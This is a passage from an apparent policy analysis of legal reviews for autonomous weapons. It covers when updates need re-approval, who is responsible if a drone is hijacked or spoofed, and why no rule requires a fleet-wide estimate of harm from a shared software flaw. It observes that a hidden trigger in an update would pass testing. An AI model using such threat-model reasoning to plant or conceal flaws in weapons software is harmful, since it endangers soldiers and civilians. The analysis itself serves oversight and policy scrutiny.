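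In rough terms, the American senior review requires new approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The modified weapon is compared with the approved weapon rather than with the previous update, which should prevent a long series of small changes from escaping review, but someone still has to notice when those changes have become substantial in total. The UN group's December draft calls for a review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects and attacks targets.

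Neither rule would prompt a review of a change made by an enemy, because the owner wouldn't know about it. A legal review also wouldn't catch a hidden trigger in an update, since the software would pass its tests, so only the security of the update chain can help in that case.

### Who answers for an attack by a hacked weapon?

A state is responsible for what its own forces do, and for what other people do on its instructions or under its control. If country C's military hackers take over country A's drone and fly it into a market, C is responsible for the attack. Country A might still have broken the law if it knew that outsiders could easily take over the drone and used it near civilians anyway, because armed forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

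If C instead only deceives A's drone with false satellite signals, the drone is still carrying out A's orders, so the attack is probably still A's, though A could argue that it made a reasonable mistake. C may share the responsibility. These conclusions depend on proof that both governments may lack, and the victims' government may have to respond before anyone finds it.

It would be harder to punish individuals. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so the clearest suspect is the hacker, whom A may never identify. A commander who launched the drone in good faith would probably be innocent. An engineer who left a default password in place might be fired but would be unlikely to be tried for war crimes. People on the owner's side are more likely to be dismissed, as three Indian officers were after India accidentally launched a missile in 2022.

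The December draft confirms that people and states can't pass their responsibility to machines, but it doesn't settle what happens when a weapon's owner blames a hacker. The draft also requires states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. Accidentally killing one's own soldiers usually doesn't break that law, so the draft might not require an investigation even after mass fratricide.

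### One weapon or the whole fleet?

None of these rules explicitly requires an estimate of the harm if one flaw affected every copy of a weapon.

| Rule | Hacking | Ability to stop the weapon | Estimate of harm across a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Developers must guard against it | Required in several forms | Not explicitly required |
| UN guiding principle (2019) | States should consider it | Not covered | Not required |
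| UN draft elements (December 2025) | Not mentioned | Timely deactivation or self-deactivation | Not required |

The American directive comes closest to addressing a software flaw shared by many weapons. It defines an unintended engagement broadly enough to include attacks on friendly forces, and it requires developers to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures. A careful reviewer could take "consequences" to mean the combined harm from all the weapons with the same flaw.

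But a change in the number of weapons does not require a new senior review. If the Pentagon approved a drone with six missiles when it planned to buy 100, a shared flaw could cause at most 600 wrong attacks. If it later bought 10,000 of these drones for the same missions, the maximum would rise to 60,000, and no new review would be required. The new command's mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", so purchases on that scale are plausible.

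The directive also refers developers to a Pentagon safety standard, Military Standard 882E, under which they can rate how often an accident will happen either to one item or across a whole fleet. This rating is useful for independent faults, but it doesn't show how many weapons would fail on the same day. The standard's most severe category begins at a single death, so a flaw that might kill one soldier could receive the same severity rating as one that might turn 100 drones on their own side.

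One reasonable objection to requiring a fleet-wide estimate is that the probability of a mass failure depends mostly on what an enemy has discovered, so any figure would be close to a guess, and a low one might reassure officials who ought to worry. Officials can still calculate the worst case without a probability, by multiplying the number of weapons that share a piece of software by the ammunition each one carries. They can then decide how many of those weapons to allow near friendly troops or a rival's border at one time.

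To do this, a military would need an up-to-date list of which weapons share which software and parts. An enemy could use the list to choose what to attack, so the military would have good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders would then find it hard to check whether anyone had made the calculation.
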